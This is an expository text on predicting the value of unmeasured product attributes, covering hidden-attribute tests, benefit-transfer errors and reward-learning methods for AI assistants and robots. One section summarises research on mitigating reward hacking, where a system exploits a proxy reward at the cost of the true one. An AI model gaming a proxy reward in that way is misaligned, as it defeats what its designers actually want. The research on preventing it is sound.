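An analyst can't wait for sales to show whether buyers value fast charging at $40, and there are too few published forecasts to show how large the error is likely to be. But the survey measured the value of 12 other features, so the analyst can check how well the same method would have predicted those. In a hidden-attribute test, the analyst:

1. removes all the data about one measured attribute;
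2. estimates everything again without it, including the other part-worths, the equation that links them to descriptors, and any settings of the model;
3. predicts the hidden attribute's value, with an interval;
4. compares the prediction with the value that people's answers gave;
5. restores the attribute and repeats the process for each of the others.

The table shows this for three of the 12 features, using the line that relates WTP to the minutes a feature saves each week.

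| Hidden feature | Prediction from all 12 features | Prediction from the other 11 | 95% interval from the other 11 | Measured WTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra hour of battery life | $20 | $19 | −$20 to $58 | $25 |
| Fingerprint reader | $10 | $4 | −$33 to $41 | $28 |
| Faster storage | $50 | $52 | $16 to $87 | $35 |

Leaving a feature in the data makes the line look more accurate than it is. The fingerprint reader saves little time but is worth $28 to buyers, so it pulls up the low end of the line. Without it, the prediction drops from $10 to $4 and the error grows from $18 to $24. For a straight line, a formula gives the same result without refitting:

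error when hidden = error when included / (1 − h), where h = 1/n + (m − m̄)² / S

The symbols mean the same as in the formula for fast charging's standard error. For the fingerprint reader, h is 0.25, so the corrected value is 18 / (1 − 0.25) = 24. The correction is largest for features that save an unusually small or large amount of time.

### How the answer leaks into the prediction

The test is fair only if nothing about the hidden attribute influences the prediction of its value. Reusing part-worths from the full model breaks this rule. With hierarchical Bayes, for example, the full model's covariance matrix already contains the hidden attribute's correlations with the others.

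Deleting the attribute's term from the model isn't always enough. If the longer-running laptops in a survey also tended to be lighter, the battery life estimate from a model without weight would include some of the value of lightness. The analyst can avoid this by keeping only the questions in which both laptops weighed the same, because weight cancels out in those.

Tuning is a less obvious source of leakage. Suppose the analyst tries 20 descriptors and keeps the one that best fits all 12 WTPs. Even if all 20 were random numbers, there would be a 64% chance that at least one correlated with the WTPs more strongly than 0.58 in either direction, enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Hiding the features one at a time afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst has already used every feature's WTP to choose the descriptor. The analyst has to repeat the whole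 search in every round, using only the other 11 features. The same applies to choosing the amount of shrinkage or the wording of a language model's prompt.

The values of similar attributes can also reveal the answer. If a survey tested both 16 GB and 32 GB of memory, the value of one is a strong hint about the value of the other, so the analyst should hide both. Whoever estimates how many minutes each feature saves shouldn't know how much people were willing to pay for it, since it is easy to overestimate the time saved by a feature known to be popular.

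The test hides the attribute from the analyst, but the respondents still saw it, unlike an attribute they were never asked about. Its presence may have changed how they valued everything else. A stricter test leaves the attribute out of a random half of the questionnaires. The analyst predicts its value from that half and compares the prediction with the value measured in the other half.

### Scores and baselines

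How to score the predictions depends on what they are for. If a company only wants to know whether buyers would like or dislike a feature, it can count how often the method gets the sign right. If it has to choose which of several features to develop, it can count how many pairs of features the method puts in the right order. In the table, the method gets two of the three pairs right, because it correctly puts storage first but reverses the other two. To set a price, the company needs to know how large the errors are. A common measure is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, which penalises large misses heavily.

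These scores mean little without a baseline. One baseline is zero, which is what an analyst assumes by leaving an attribute out of the forecast. Another is the average value of the other attributes. Over the 12 features in the example, the root-mean-square error is about $47 for zero, $27 for the average and $17 for the line, so using minutes saved improves the predictions. Even a perfect method would have an error of about $5, because the survey measures each WTP imprecisely.

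An analyst who tested only the three features in the table would have drawn the opposite conclusion. For those three, the line's error is also about $17, but using the average of the other features gives a smaller error of about $13.

For rank, however, it is better to compare the method with guessing, which gets half of the pairs right, than with the average. Hiding a valuable feature lowers the average of those that remain, so the average always ranks the features in reverse order.

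A method's accuracy at predicting signs (whether people like or dislike a feature) should also be compared with a baseline. Getting the sign right for all 12 features in the example shows no skill, because everyone likes saving time. Suppose instead that the analyst tests 12 features that buyers might like or dislike, and the method gets 10 signs right. That is 83%, but the 95% interval for the method's true success rate runs from about 52% to 98%. A method that is right only 52% of the time would still get at least 10 out of 12 in about one in 40 such tests. If buyers liked nine of the 12 features, always guessing "like" would get nine right, only one fewer than the method.

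With 50 correct signs out of 60, the interval would narrow to about 71–92%. Both calculations treat the features as separate tests, which they often aren't. For instance, two of the three features that Brand and colleagues withheld from their language model were toothpaste flavours.

The analyst should also count how often the interval contains the measured value. A good 95% interval should usually contain it for at least 11 of the 12 attributes. But an interval that covers only 80% of values would also do so in 27% of tests, so a test with 12 attributes can detect only badly overconfident intervals. The width matters too, since an interval from −$1,000 to $1,000 would contain the measured value every time.

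The test can't detect a wrong price coefficient, because it distorts the predicted and measured values equally.

### Attributes that nobody thought to measure

The test's main weakness is that it can hide only attributes that somebody chose to measure. A method that works for the attributes the designers shortlisted may fail for one that nobody considered.

The error could be large. Suppose the designers had a long list of candidate features and, for any given amount of time saved, included the half that buyers value more. The features they left out would then be worth about $37 less, on average, than a line fitted to the 12 measured features predicts. If fast charging were one of them, we would expect it to be worth about $3 instead of $40. The results of the hidden-attribute test would not change, because it never uses the features that were left out.

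Real designers can't choose this well, so the gap would usually be smaller. It could also reverse, since an attribute may be missing because nobody realised how much it mattered, like whatever discouraged commuters from walking to BART.

A company that has run surveys for several years can make the test more realistic by using only the attributes in its 2020 survey to predict the values of those that first appeared in 2024. The newer attributes were missing in 2020 for the same sorts of reasons that attributes are missing from the current survey. But the company did eventually think of them, so the test provides little evidence about how accurate the estimates are for attributes the company still overlooks.

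### Values reused in a new place

Environmental economists have run similar tests for decades, but on estimates for new places rather than new attributes. A government that wants to know what cleaner water in one river is worth often can't afford a new survey, so it borrows a value from a survey about another river. Economists call this benefit transfer. The place originally surveyed is the study site, and the place where the borrowed value is applied is the policy site.

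To test a transfer, researchers also survey people at the policy site. OECD's *Value transfer* explains that they usually treat each site in turn as the target and compare the borrowed value with the site's own. The error is

|borrowed value / measured value − 1| × 100%

If the borrowed value is $60 and the site's own survey gives $40, the error is 50%. If the borrowed value is $40 and the survey gives $60, the error is 33%. The error can't exceed 100% when a positive estimate is too low, but it has no limit when the estimate is too high.

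*Measurement, generalization, and publication* (Rosenberger and Stanley, 2006) reports that tests of this kind had found errors ranging from a few per cent to more than 100%. *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (Kaul, Boyle and colleagues, 2013) has the largest collection, with 1,071 errors from 31 studies. The median error was 39%, but a few very large errors raised the mean to 172%. In the worst case, the borrowed value was about 76 times the measured value.

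When Kaul and colleagues removed 146 outliers, the median transfer error fell to 33% and the mean to 42%. That mean seems to be the source of the OECD's average of "about 40%". Removing outliers is reasonable when studying what causes ordinary errors, but an analyst can't tell in advance whether a transfer will be an outlier. About one transfer in seven had an error above 172%.

If the $40 estimate for fast charging had the median error of 39%, the value measured by a survey would be either $29 or $66. Half of the transfers had larger errors, even though they usually involved the same kind of good in another place. The error may well be larger for a feature whose value nobody has measured anywhere.

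#### Why the record may be too favourable

Tests of transfers are often easier than real transfers, in which the analyst borrows from a survey designed for another purpose. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2021) point out in *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers* that researchers often design the two surveys in a test together and give them identical features.

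Agreement between two surveys also doesn't prove that either is right, because both can have the same bias. Johnston and colleagues know of no test that compared a transferred value with one that researchers could presume to be true. Nobody observes what cleaner water is worth to the people who live near it. Some researchers test whether the two surveys' values differ significantly, but small, noisy surveys can easily pass that test even when the values are far apart, so the size of the error is more informative.

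Rosenberger and Stanley divide the errors in a transfer into three kinds. Measurement error comes from the original survey, including the many judgements researchers had to make in conducting it. Generalisation error comes from applying the result to a different place. The third kind arises because journals select studies for reasons that may have little to do with providing accurate values to borrow, so the published values may be unrepresentative. These errors can partly cancel. If the original survey overstated willingness to pay and the new site's residents care more than the old site's, the borrowed value may be accurate only by coincidence.

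### What makes a transfer more accurate

The simplest method is to copy a value unchanged. A function transfer copies an equation instead, and enters the policy site's own characteristics. The OECD chapter gives an invented example:

WTP = 3 + 0.5 × income − 0.3 × age + 2.2 × education

If people at the new site are 20 years older but otherwise similar, the equation lowers their estimated WTP by 6, much as the value of fast charging can be predicted from the minutes it saves. This adjustment can matter a great deal when the characteristics vary widely. The OECD cites estimates that a moderately sized outdoor recreation site in the UK could be worth from £1,000 to £65,000 a year depending only on its location, largely because of how many people live nearby.

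Kaul and colleagues used regression to compare the errors of different kinds of transfer. With outliers removed, copying a value gave errors about 11 percentage points larger than using a function. Errors were about 13 points smaller when several studies were combined, and about 11 points smaller with geographical similarity. They were about 25 points larger for changes in the quality of an environmental good than for changes in its quantity. The studies compared also differed in other ways, so adding a second study may not reduce the error by exactly 13 points.

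The result for quality is discouraging for anyone valuing a new attribute. One possible explanation is that surveys can describe a quantity in the same units everywhere, while "better water quality" may mean different things at different sites. Fast charging could also mean different things to different buyers.

Adjusting an estimate for measured characteristics helps only if those characteristics explain the differences in value. *Benefit transfer in Europe* (2004) tested how well estimates of what people would pay to avoid episodes of ill health transfer between countries. Copying values from one country to another without adjustment gave an average error of 38%, and adjusting for health, income and other characteristics didn't reduce it. Willingness to pay differed consistently between countries, but the measured characteristics couldn't explain why.

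A study of water conservation had more success. As the OECD recounts, Brouwer and colleagues asked people in Greece, Italy, Spain and Australia to choose between combinations of river health, water restrictions and bills. Pooling data from several countries and adjusting for social and economic differences reduced the error considerably, but the adjustment couldn't remove differences in taste that no measured factor explained.

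### Economic models outside the setting where they were fitted

A flexible machine-learning model might find patterns that a simple equation misses, but those patterns may not hold elsewhere. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using data on how people value lotteries, drawn from 44 groups of people in 14 papers. Each person had stated the guaranteed amount of money they considered as good as a given lottery.

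The models Andrews and colleagues compared included prospect theory, an economic model with four parameters for how people value gains and losses and how they distort probabilities, and a random forest, a machine-learning model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained the models on some of a group's answers and tested them on others from the same group. The random forest had a smaller error than prospect theory in 38 of the 44 groups, but the difference was small, with prospect theory's error averaging 1.06 times the random forest's.

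They then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another group's answers, for every pair of groups. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the smallest error that any of the models achieved when fitted to the target group itself. In an earlier version of the paper, by Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), the 5th to 95th percentile range of this ratio was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes predicted a new group almost as well as the best model fitted to that group, but the random forest's bad predictions were much worse.

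Andrews and colleagues tested whether the random forest had learned quirks of one group that didn't apply to another. They used 30 groups from different countries, nearly all of which had valued the same 28 lotteries. The random forest predicted new groups' valuations about as well as prospect theory did. But when the researchers fitted the models to one lottery and predicted the value of another, the economic models were far better, so the random forest's difficulty was with new lotteries.

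In a simplified version of their example, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on that one valuation predicts $3 for every lottery. In an economic model, that valuation reflects dislike of risk. For a lottery with a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, the economic model predicts a value of about $11. The tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery always pays at least $10.

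A new attribute is more like a new question than a new group of people, so this result supports using simple equations with a good reason behind them. Lotteries are an easy case, however, because prizes and probabilities describe a new lottery completely, whereas minutes saved may leave out much of what buyers like about fast charging.

In the same study, the machine-learning models transferred less well with settings tuned to predict other answers from the same group than with their default settings. This is another reason to choose settings by hiding whole attributes rather than individual choices.

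#### What past errors can guarantee

Andrews and colleagues also show how to turn past transfer errors into a forecast of the next one. Suppose an analyst has data from n settings and fits the model to r of them at a time. If the next setting comes from the same distribution as the others, the chance that its error lies between the (1 − τ) and τ quantiles of the past errors is at least

(2τ − 1) × (n − r) / (n + 1)

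For the lotteries, n is 44, r is 1 and τ is 0.95, so the guarantee is 0.9 × 43/45 = 86%.

The guarantee is much weaker with 12 laptop features as the settings. If the analyst fits the line to six features at a time, the formula can't guarantee more than 6/13, or 46%, coverage, even for a range that covers every past error. This minimum holds for any distribution of errors. The 95% interval for fast charging has a higher confidence level because it relies on the assumption that features are normally distributed around the line.

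Even the 46% applies only if the new feature comes from the same distribution as the measured ones, and designers' shortlists make that doubtful. Andrews and colleagues give a similar example from energy conservation, where Allcott found in 2015 that the sites of some well-known experiments had characteristics related to how well the programme worked there, so later sites could differ systematically. The earlier version of their paper adds that forecasts from before a policy change to after it, such as the one for BART, are unlikely to meet this same-distribution condition. An analyst would need a collection of such before-and-after pairs.

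The method can allow for a limited difference between the old and new settings. Suppose the new setting's distribution makes any given dataset between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely as the old one does. The n + 1 in the formula then becomes n + Γ². With Γ = 2, the guarantee for the lotteries falls from 86% to 81%, and the range of errors has to widen to cover the worst case. The analyst has to choose Γ by judgement, because data from the old settings can't show how different the new one will be.

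An analyst may have good grounds for preferring one method to another without knowing how unusual the new setting is or how large the chosen method's error will be. For example, the worst-case upper bound on the transfer error was lower for prospect theory than for the random forest at every value of Γ, the assumed limit on how unusual the new setting can be.

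## Deciding whether to act, hold back or ask

People and machines often have to decide with only a rough estimate of an attribute's value. Suppose Maria's AI shopping assistant has her part-worths for price, battery life and weight. It finds a laptop that is $10 cheaper than her best alternative and otherwise differs only in having a glossy screen. Every screen in her survey was matt, so her answers provide no information about gloss. From other sources, the assistant estimates an 80% chance that she won't mind the gloss and a 20% chance that she would pay $30 to avoid the reflections. Buying the glossy laptop would leave her either $10 better off or $20 worse off.

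If the assistant treats the unknown value as zero, it counts only the $10 saving and buys the glossy laptop. If it uses the average estimate, it calculates an expected gain of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = $4 and also buys the glossy one. If it guards against bad values, it buys the matt one to avoid a possible $20 loss.

If the possible loss is $60 instead, the expected gain becomes −$4, so an assistant that uses the average also refuses. An assistant that treats the value as zero still buys, and would buy no matter how large the loss was.

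Using the average gives the best results over many decisions if the probabilities are right. Guarding against bad values makes most sense when the probabilities are little more than guesses and the loss would be hard to undo. Either way, the assistant needs a way to work out which values are still possible given what people have told it.

### A stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to do this for robots. In its example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function (a rule for scoring the robot's behaviour) that favours quick routes and penalises grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought to penalise. If it follows her reward function literally, it may drive straight in.

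Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, but only in the situations she had in mind. It assumes she probably chose a reward that makes the robot behave well on her training map, so any other reward that produces the same behaviour there could equally be the one she wants.

Let w be the weights of Alice's true reward, which work like part-worths, and let s be the weights she wrote down. φ(s) contains the average totals of each feature, such as squares of grass crossed, when the robot follows s on the training map M. The true value of that behaviour is w · φ(s), each weight multiplied by its total and added up. The probability that Alice writes s is

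P(s | w, M) = exp[β w · φ(s)] / Z(w), with Z(w) = ∫ exp[β w · φ(v)] dv

Here v ranges over all the rewards she could have written, and a larger β means that she is better at choosing among them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) × exp[β w · φ(s)] / Z(w)

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one across three squares of grass and one across five squares of dirt. Each square of dirt costs 1, and the robot initially assigns equal probability to a square of grass costing 1 or 3. Alice can choose between two rewards, one for each route, and she chooses the one that sends the robot across the dirt. With β = 1, the probability that she makes this choice is 98% if grass costs 3 and 12% if it costs 1. The posterior probability that grass costs 3 is therefore 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12) = 89%.

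Suppose lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 a square, with equal probability. Neither route crosses lava, so its value cancels out of the comparison, as the laptops' weight did when they all weighed the same. After the calculation, each value still has a probability of one third.

Z(w) is the hard part to compute in practice, because the computer has to plan the robot's behaviour under every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it with a sample of possible rewards in one method, and in another by treating Alice's reward as if she had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

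### Planning for the worst case

On a new map, the robot can reach the target by crossing one square of lava or six squares of dirt. The average value of lava is zero, so a robot that plans with the average takes the lava route, as does one that follows Alice's reward literally. A cautious robot compares the worst cases, −10 for the lava and −6 for the dirt, and takes the dirt route.

Planning with the average is a problem in this example because the average of zero came from the prior, and nothing Alice did supports it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that planning with the average ignores the uncertainty the method calculated. That isn't a mistake in itself, since an average already takes account of the size and probability of each loss.

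The worst case also comes from the prior. If the detour took 12 squares, the cautious robot would cross the lava, because the worst value on its list was only −10. In the experiments, the list was a random sample from the posterior, so a larger sample could make the robot more cautious without any new evidence about lava.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Buying the glossy laptop could leave Maria $20 worse off than buying the matt one, so a cautious assistant buys the matt one. But if the assistant's reference point is the glossy laptop, switching to the matt one could lose her the $10 saving, so by the same rule, it keeps the glossy one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for their robot. The average behaviour on the training map worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

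### The lava experiments

They tested the method on simulated grids with lava only in the test maps, where it covered 5% of the squares. They measured how often the robot crossed lava in four versions of the problem:

1. The robot had a sensor that identified lava, but the training map gave no information about lava's value.
2. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other.
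3. The robot had no lava sensor. It received 50 numbers for each square, and the researchers fitted the stated reward to examples of grass, dirt and target squares.
4. A classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, so it had to give lava one of those labels.

In the first three versions, the cautious robot was much better at avoiding lava than one that followed the stated reward literally. In the third, it did so even though nobody had told it that lava existed. All the methods did much worse in the fourth version, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

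These results show that the method can detect when a stated reward is unreliable, but the test was lenient. The score counted only lava crossings, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. The researchers didn't compare the method with a simple rule such as avoiding unfamiliar squares. They also simulated Alice, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kinds of mistakes the formula assumes.

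The fourth version shows why the robot must be able to represent the new feature. Once the classifier has labelled lava as a target, the planner can't tell the two apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that records terrain only as red, green and blue values. A weighted sum of those values probably can't express what Alice wants, so none of the rewards the robot considers would be right. Similarly, a shopping assistant can't be cautious about gloss if its product data don't include the screen's finish.

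The other main limit is that the robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good. If the unfamiliar square contained a pot of gold worth +10, the cautious robot would still take the six-square detour and end up 16 worse off.

### Caution in larger problems

Later researchers have applied worst-case planning to much larger problems. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start with a stated reward and a familiar way of behaving. They assume the stated and true rewards have a correlation of r in the situations that behaviour leads to. They then train a system to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits this assumption.

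Suppose new behaviour raises the stated reward by G, measured in standard deviations. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how much the new behaviour changes which situations arise. The true reward then changes by at least

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

With G = 1 and D = 2, the true reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.46 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.4, it could fall by as much as 0.52, so keeping the familiar behaviour is safer.

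The guarantee fails if the new behaviour leads to situations that never arose before. The correlation provides no information about them, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. To avoid needless caution, Liu and colleagues also developed a version restricted to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and braking in traffic.

The researchers tested both versions in simulations that included traffic control, pandemic policy and language-model training. Both had better worst-case results than an earlier method in the simulations where they were tested. The researchers then scored the trained systems with features that had been missing from the stated reward, such as the political damage from pandemic restrictions. The general version's performance hardly changed, but the version restricted to known features performed worse. Assuming that the list of features is complete allows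 more precise caution, but this helps less when a feature is missing.

The scores left out runs that reached situations the familiar behaviour never reached, so they are weak evidence about a case like lava. Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose r. They searched for the value with the best worst-case result, and that value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across the simulations.

### When a question is worth its cost

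Maria's assistant has another option, which is to ask her whether she minds a glossy screen. Suppose the interruption costs her the equivalent of $5 and her answer is always right. If she doesn't mind, the assistant buys the glossy laptop and gains her $10. If she does, it buys the matt one and loses nothing. Asking is therefore worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 − 5 = $3

| Possible loss | Buy without asking | Buy the matt laptop | Ask first |
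|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $4 | $0 | $3 |
| $25 | $3 | $0 | $3 |
| $60 | −$4 | $0 | $3 |

The assistant should buy the glossy laptop without asking if the possible loss is $20, but it should ask first if the possible loss is $60. The chance that she minds is 20% in both cases, so the assistant has to consider the cost of a mistake as well as its uncertainty when deciding whether to ask.

Asking Maria is useful only if her answer could change which laptop the assistant buys. If the possible loss is $20, the assistant would buy the glossy laptop without asking, so her answer has a one-in-five chance of saving her $20, which is worth $4. If the possible loss is $60, it would buy the matt one without asking, so her answer has a four-in-five chance of gaining her $10, which is worth $8. Asking would never be worthwhile here if it cost more than $8, however large the possible loss.

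People's answers about unfamiliar attributes aren't always right. If Maria's answer had only a 90% chance of being correct, asking would be worth 0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × loss − 5. The assistant should then buy without asking if the possible loss is below about $32, ask if it is between $32 and $110, and buy the matt laptop without asking if it is higher, because asking would still leave a 2% chance of wrongly buying the glossy one.

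### Choosing what to ask

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be an important use of their method. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose these questions. In its example, Alice wants software to book her flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the software picks the best flight in her test set, a $7 daytime flight with no stops. The software never wrongly picked an overnight flight during testing, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and it later books one she doesn't want.

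Her finished reward shows only which flight she likes best. To learn more, the software asks her to choose between two rewards that she would never have written herself. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which shows that she would pay $2 more to avoid flying overnight.

The method looks for the question with the highest expected information gain:

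information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the true reward were known

The second term rules out questions that are hard to predict only because the person would answer at random. If Alice can't tell two flights apart, she is equally likely to pick either one whatever her true reward is, so the gain is zero. If she would be certain to pick one flight under half of the possible rewards and the other flight under the rest, the gain is one bit, the most a question with two answers can provide.

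Mindermann and colleagues tested this on simulated people, with 20 features and up to 20 questions. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets of rewards led to better decisions in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design did. Choosing the questions for information gain worked even better.

However, information gain doesn't depend on what a mistake would cost. Asking Maria about gloss provides 0.72 bits whether she stands to lose $20 or $60. Asking which of two equally priced charger colours she prefers could provide a full bit, although the answer hardly matters. An assistant that can ask only one question should choose the one that improves its decisions most, even if another would teach it more about her.

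### Showing people new situations

Active inverse reward design can't estimate the value of lava if no training map contains any. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to address this by choosing the maps as well as the questions.

Designers may find it easier to cover many situations if they write a separate reward for each one. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people do this for a set of maps, then multiplied the probabilities from all the maps to infer one common reward. In tests on grids and a robot arm, people took 51% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the maps. On new maps, the gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible was also 70% smaller. The method helped most when each map contained only some of the features. The robot planned with the average of the posterior, which is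 less risky when every feature appears on at least one map.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) tests software that proposes situations to the person designing a reward. In a simple driving simulation, the software looked for the arrangement of cars and obstacles that would reveal most about the designer's true reward, and the designer then revised the stated reward to work in that arrangement. When fourteen robotics experts tried the method, their final rewards led to fewer collisions and other violations on average than when the software proposed random or crowded roads. Some of the most useful situations looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed.

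If a designer adds a feature partway through, the method reinterprets all the earlier rewards with that feature included. An earlier reward that left it out counts only as evidence about the routes the car took, not as evidence that the feature is worth zero. But the software can propose only situations that the simulator can produce, so a feature that nobody built into the simulator will still be missing from the reward when the car reaches the road.

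### Features that people neglected

Sometimes an attribute varied, but people paid no attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee by guiding its arm. The cup stays upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies widely. The demonstrations look the same whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

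One method compares how much each feature varies in people's demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the robot does or doesn't control it. The robot then names the features that people seem to have neglected and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, demonstrations after such a request raised the robot's score by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while additional demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The robot always named the right feature in this study, which it wouldn't always do in practice.

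In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), people choose between two movements instead of giving extra demonstrations. Before asking, the robot keeps what it learned about the features people taught well and discards its estimates for the neglected ones, so the most informative questions are about the neglected features. In simulations, the robot scored 13% higher after five questions than when it started from all its original estimates.

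If the robot wrongly infers that people neglected a feature, it throws away a good estimate and has to learn it again. The method also sets the values of some features close to zero because a language model classifies them as irrelevant to the task. This usually reduces the number of questions needed, but for anyone with an unusual preference, it brings back the policy of treating an unknown value as zero.

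Asking only about the neglected feature can also go wrong. When simulated people considered only that feature in their answers, the robot improved quickly at first. But if it was the only neglected feature, the robot later got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance it against the others. For the same reason, Maria's assistant needs to know how many dollars a matt screen is worth to her, not just that she prefers one.

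### Learning a feature the system lacks

All of these questions require a system that already has the relevant feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) deals with a robot that lacks it. Suppose the robot is carrying coffee over a laptop and someone pushes its arm away, but the robot's only features are the cup's angle and height above the table. The robot estimates how well any weights on those features could explain the push. If none explains it well, the robot concludes that a feature is missing.

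The robot then asks the person for feature traces, which are movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. In this case, the person moves the arm from above the laptop to a comfortable distance, several times and in different directions. A neural network learns the feature from these traces by giving each position a score, and it is trained with the logit formula to score earlier positions in a trace higher than later ones. A single trace with 39 positions gives 741 such comparisons, so a few traces can be enough. The robot adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then adjusts that weight using the original push, which shows that the feature matters to the person.

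In three tasks on a robot arm, the rewards learned this way were closer to the true ones than those a neural network learned from full demonstrations. Twelve people taught features in a simulator, and their results were much closer to an expert's than to random guessing. But they had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

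Feature traces may not be the best way to fill the gap. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared them with its own method, which combines the three kinds of input in the title. The combined method did better whenever features were missing, even though the simulated person provided ten traces for each feature. An unexplained push also doesn't always mean that a feature is missing. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the robot check whether a familiar object has moved, since explaining a push near a laptop's new position may not require a new feature.

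A robot that learns from being pushed has to make a mistake before it can be corrected. Suppose Maria's assistant will face the same choice about gloss ten times, and she will complain after the first purchase if she minds. With a possible loss of $20, buying first and learning from her reaction is worth 4 + 9 × 8 = $76, slightly more than the $75 from asking at the start. With a possible loss of $60, buying first is worth $68, which is less than asking. Learning from corrections therefore suits mistakes that do little harm and are easy to notice, and would be a poor way to learn about dangers such as lava.

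A person can also describe the missing feature in words. FLEX, a method from the 2026 paper *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, uses a language model to interpret corrections such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The model can add distance from the laptop as a feature, widen it to cover all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. In simulated tasks that needed all three changes, FLEX scored 0.99 out of 1, compared with 0.69 for a method that could only add features.

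Widening the feature lets the robot protect a phone that nobody has mentioned, but it assumes that the person feels the same about phones as about laptops. According to the paper, the language model's common sense works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. FLEX also uses words only to decide which features matter. If someone tells the robot to stay even further from the laptop, the robot needs new demonstrations to learn how much further.

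## Asking people about an attribute they have never experienced

Maria's shopping assistant can ask her whether she minds a glossy screen, but if she has only used matt ones, she may have no view. She may also picture gloss wrongly, perhaps by imagining the screen in a dim shop instead of on her desk beside a window. A manufacturer that asks people how much they would pay for fast charging has a further problem, because they won't have to pay the amounts they state.

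These problems are worst for what marketing researchers call "really new products", which use new technology and require people to learn new habits. *Information acceleration to improve strategic management decisions*, a study of a future electric car, argues that customers can say almost nothing meaningful about such a product in a standard survey because they have nothing similar to compare it with.

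### What an answer reveals

Researchers disagree about whether people have a value for an unfamiliar attribute before anyone asks. Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often construct their preferences while answering. His evidence includes preference reversals, in which two questions that should produce the same ranking don't. In a later book, also called *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic give choosing and pricing as an example. A buyer might choose a laptop with fast charging over one with a bigger battery, yet name a higher price for the one with the bigger battery.

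The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes*. On this view, people have stable preferences but need experience to find out what they are. Their first answers can be badly wrong but should stabilize with practice.

Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow* (2008), accepts that a question's wording and context affect people's answers. He thinks much of the evidence that preferences are constructed arises because people find it hard to judge an attribute on its own, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. He argues that people also have inherent preferences, which can make them receptive even to products that don't exist yet. These preferences have the most influence when people experience the product.

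*Preference construction and preference stability (2008)*, a reply to Simonson, objects that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear. It also points out that constructed preferences can be stable, and that construction can affect how much people enjoy a product as well as what they predict.

Suppose people who read one description of fast charging give an average WTP of $60, and people who read another give an average of $20. If both groups average $35 after using it for a month, Plott's hypothesis fits well, and $35 is the value to predict. If their averages are still far apart, at $55 and $25, fast charging has no single value independent of the question. The analyst should then predict the answer to a particular question, preferably one that resembles the choice buyers will face in a shop.

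Simonson's view is the most encouraging for analysts who want to predict an unasked value from a person's other tastes, because it holds that the disposition already exists. Evidence that people's earlier answers about battery life predicted who liked fast charging after using it would support this view. Agreement between the two groups would not settle the dispute, because people might construct the same answer from the same experience.

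### The same bags on a screen and in the hand

*Accounting for Discrepancies between Online and Offline Product Evaluations* (Dzyabura, Jagabathula and Muller, 2018) measured how much people's valuations of a product change when they handle it. In the study, 122 people rated 20 messenger bags on a screen, from "definitely not buy" to "definitely buy", and then rated real bags laid out on a table. Another 40 people handled the bags first.

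Dividing each feature's effect on the ratings by the effect of a dollar gives these approximate values.

| Feature | On screen, before handling | In hand, same people | On screen, after handling (other group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large instead of small | $25 | −$41 | −$13 |
| Laptop sleeve | $56 | $117 | $84 |
| File divider | $37 | $69 | $54 |
| Strap pad | $46 | $33 | $42 |
| Water bottle pocket | $41 | $23 | $28 |
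| Colourful instead of black | −$96 | −$95 | −$22 |

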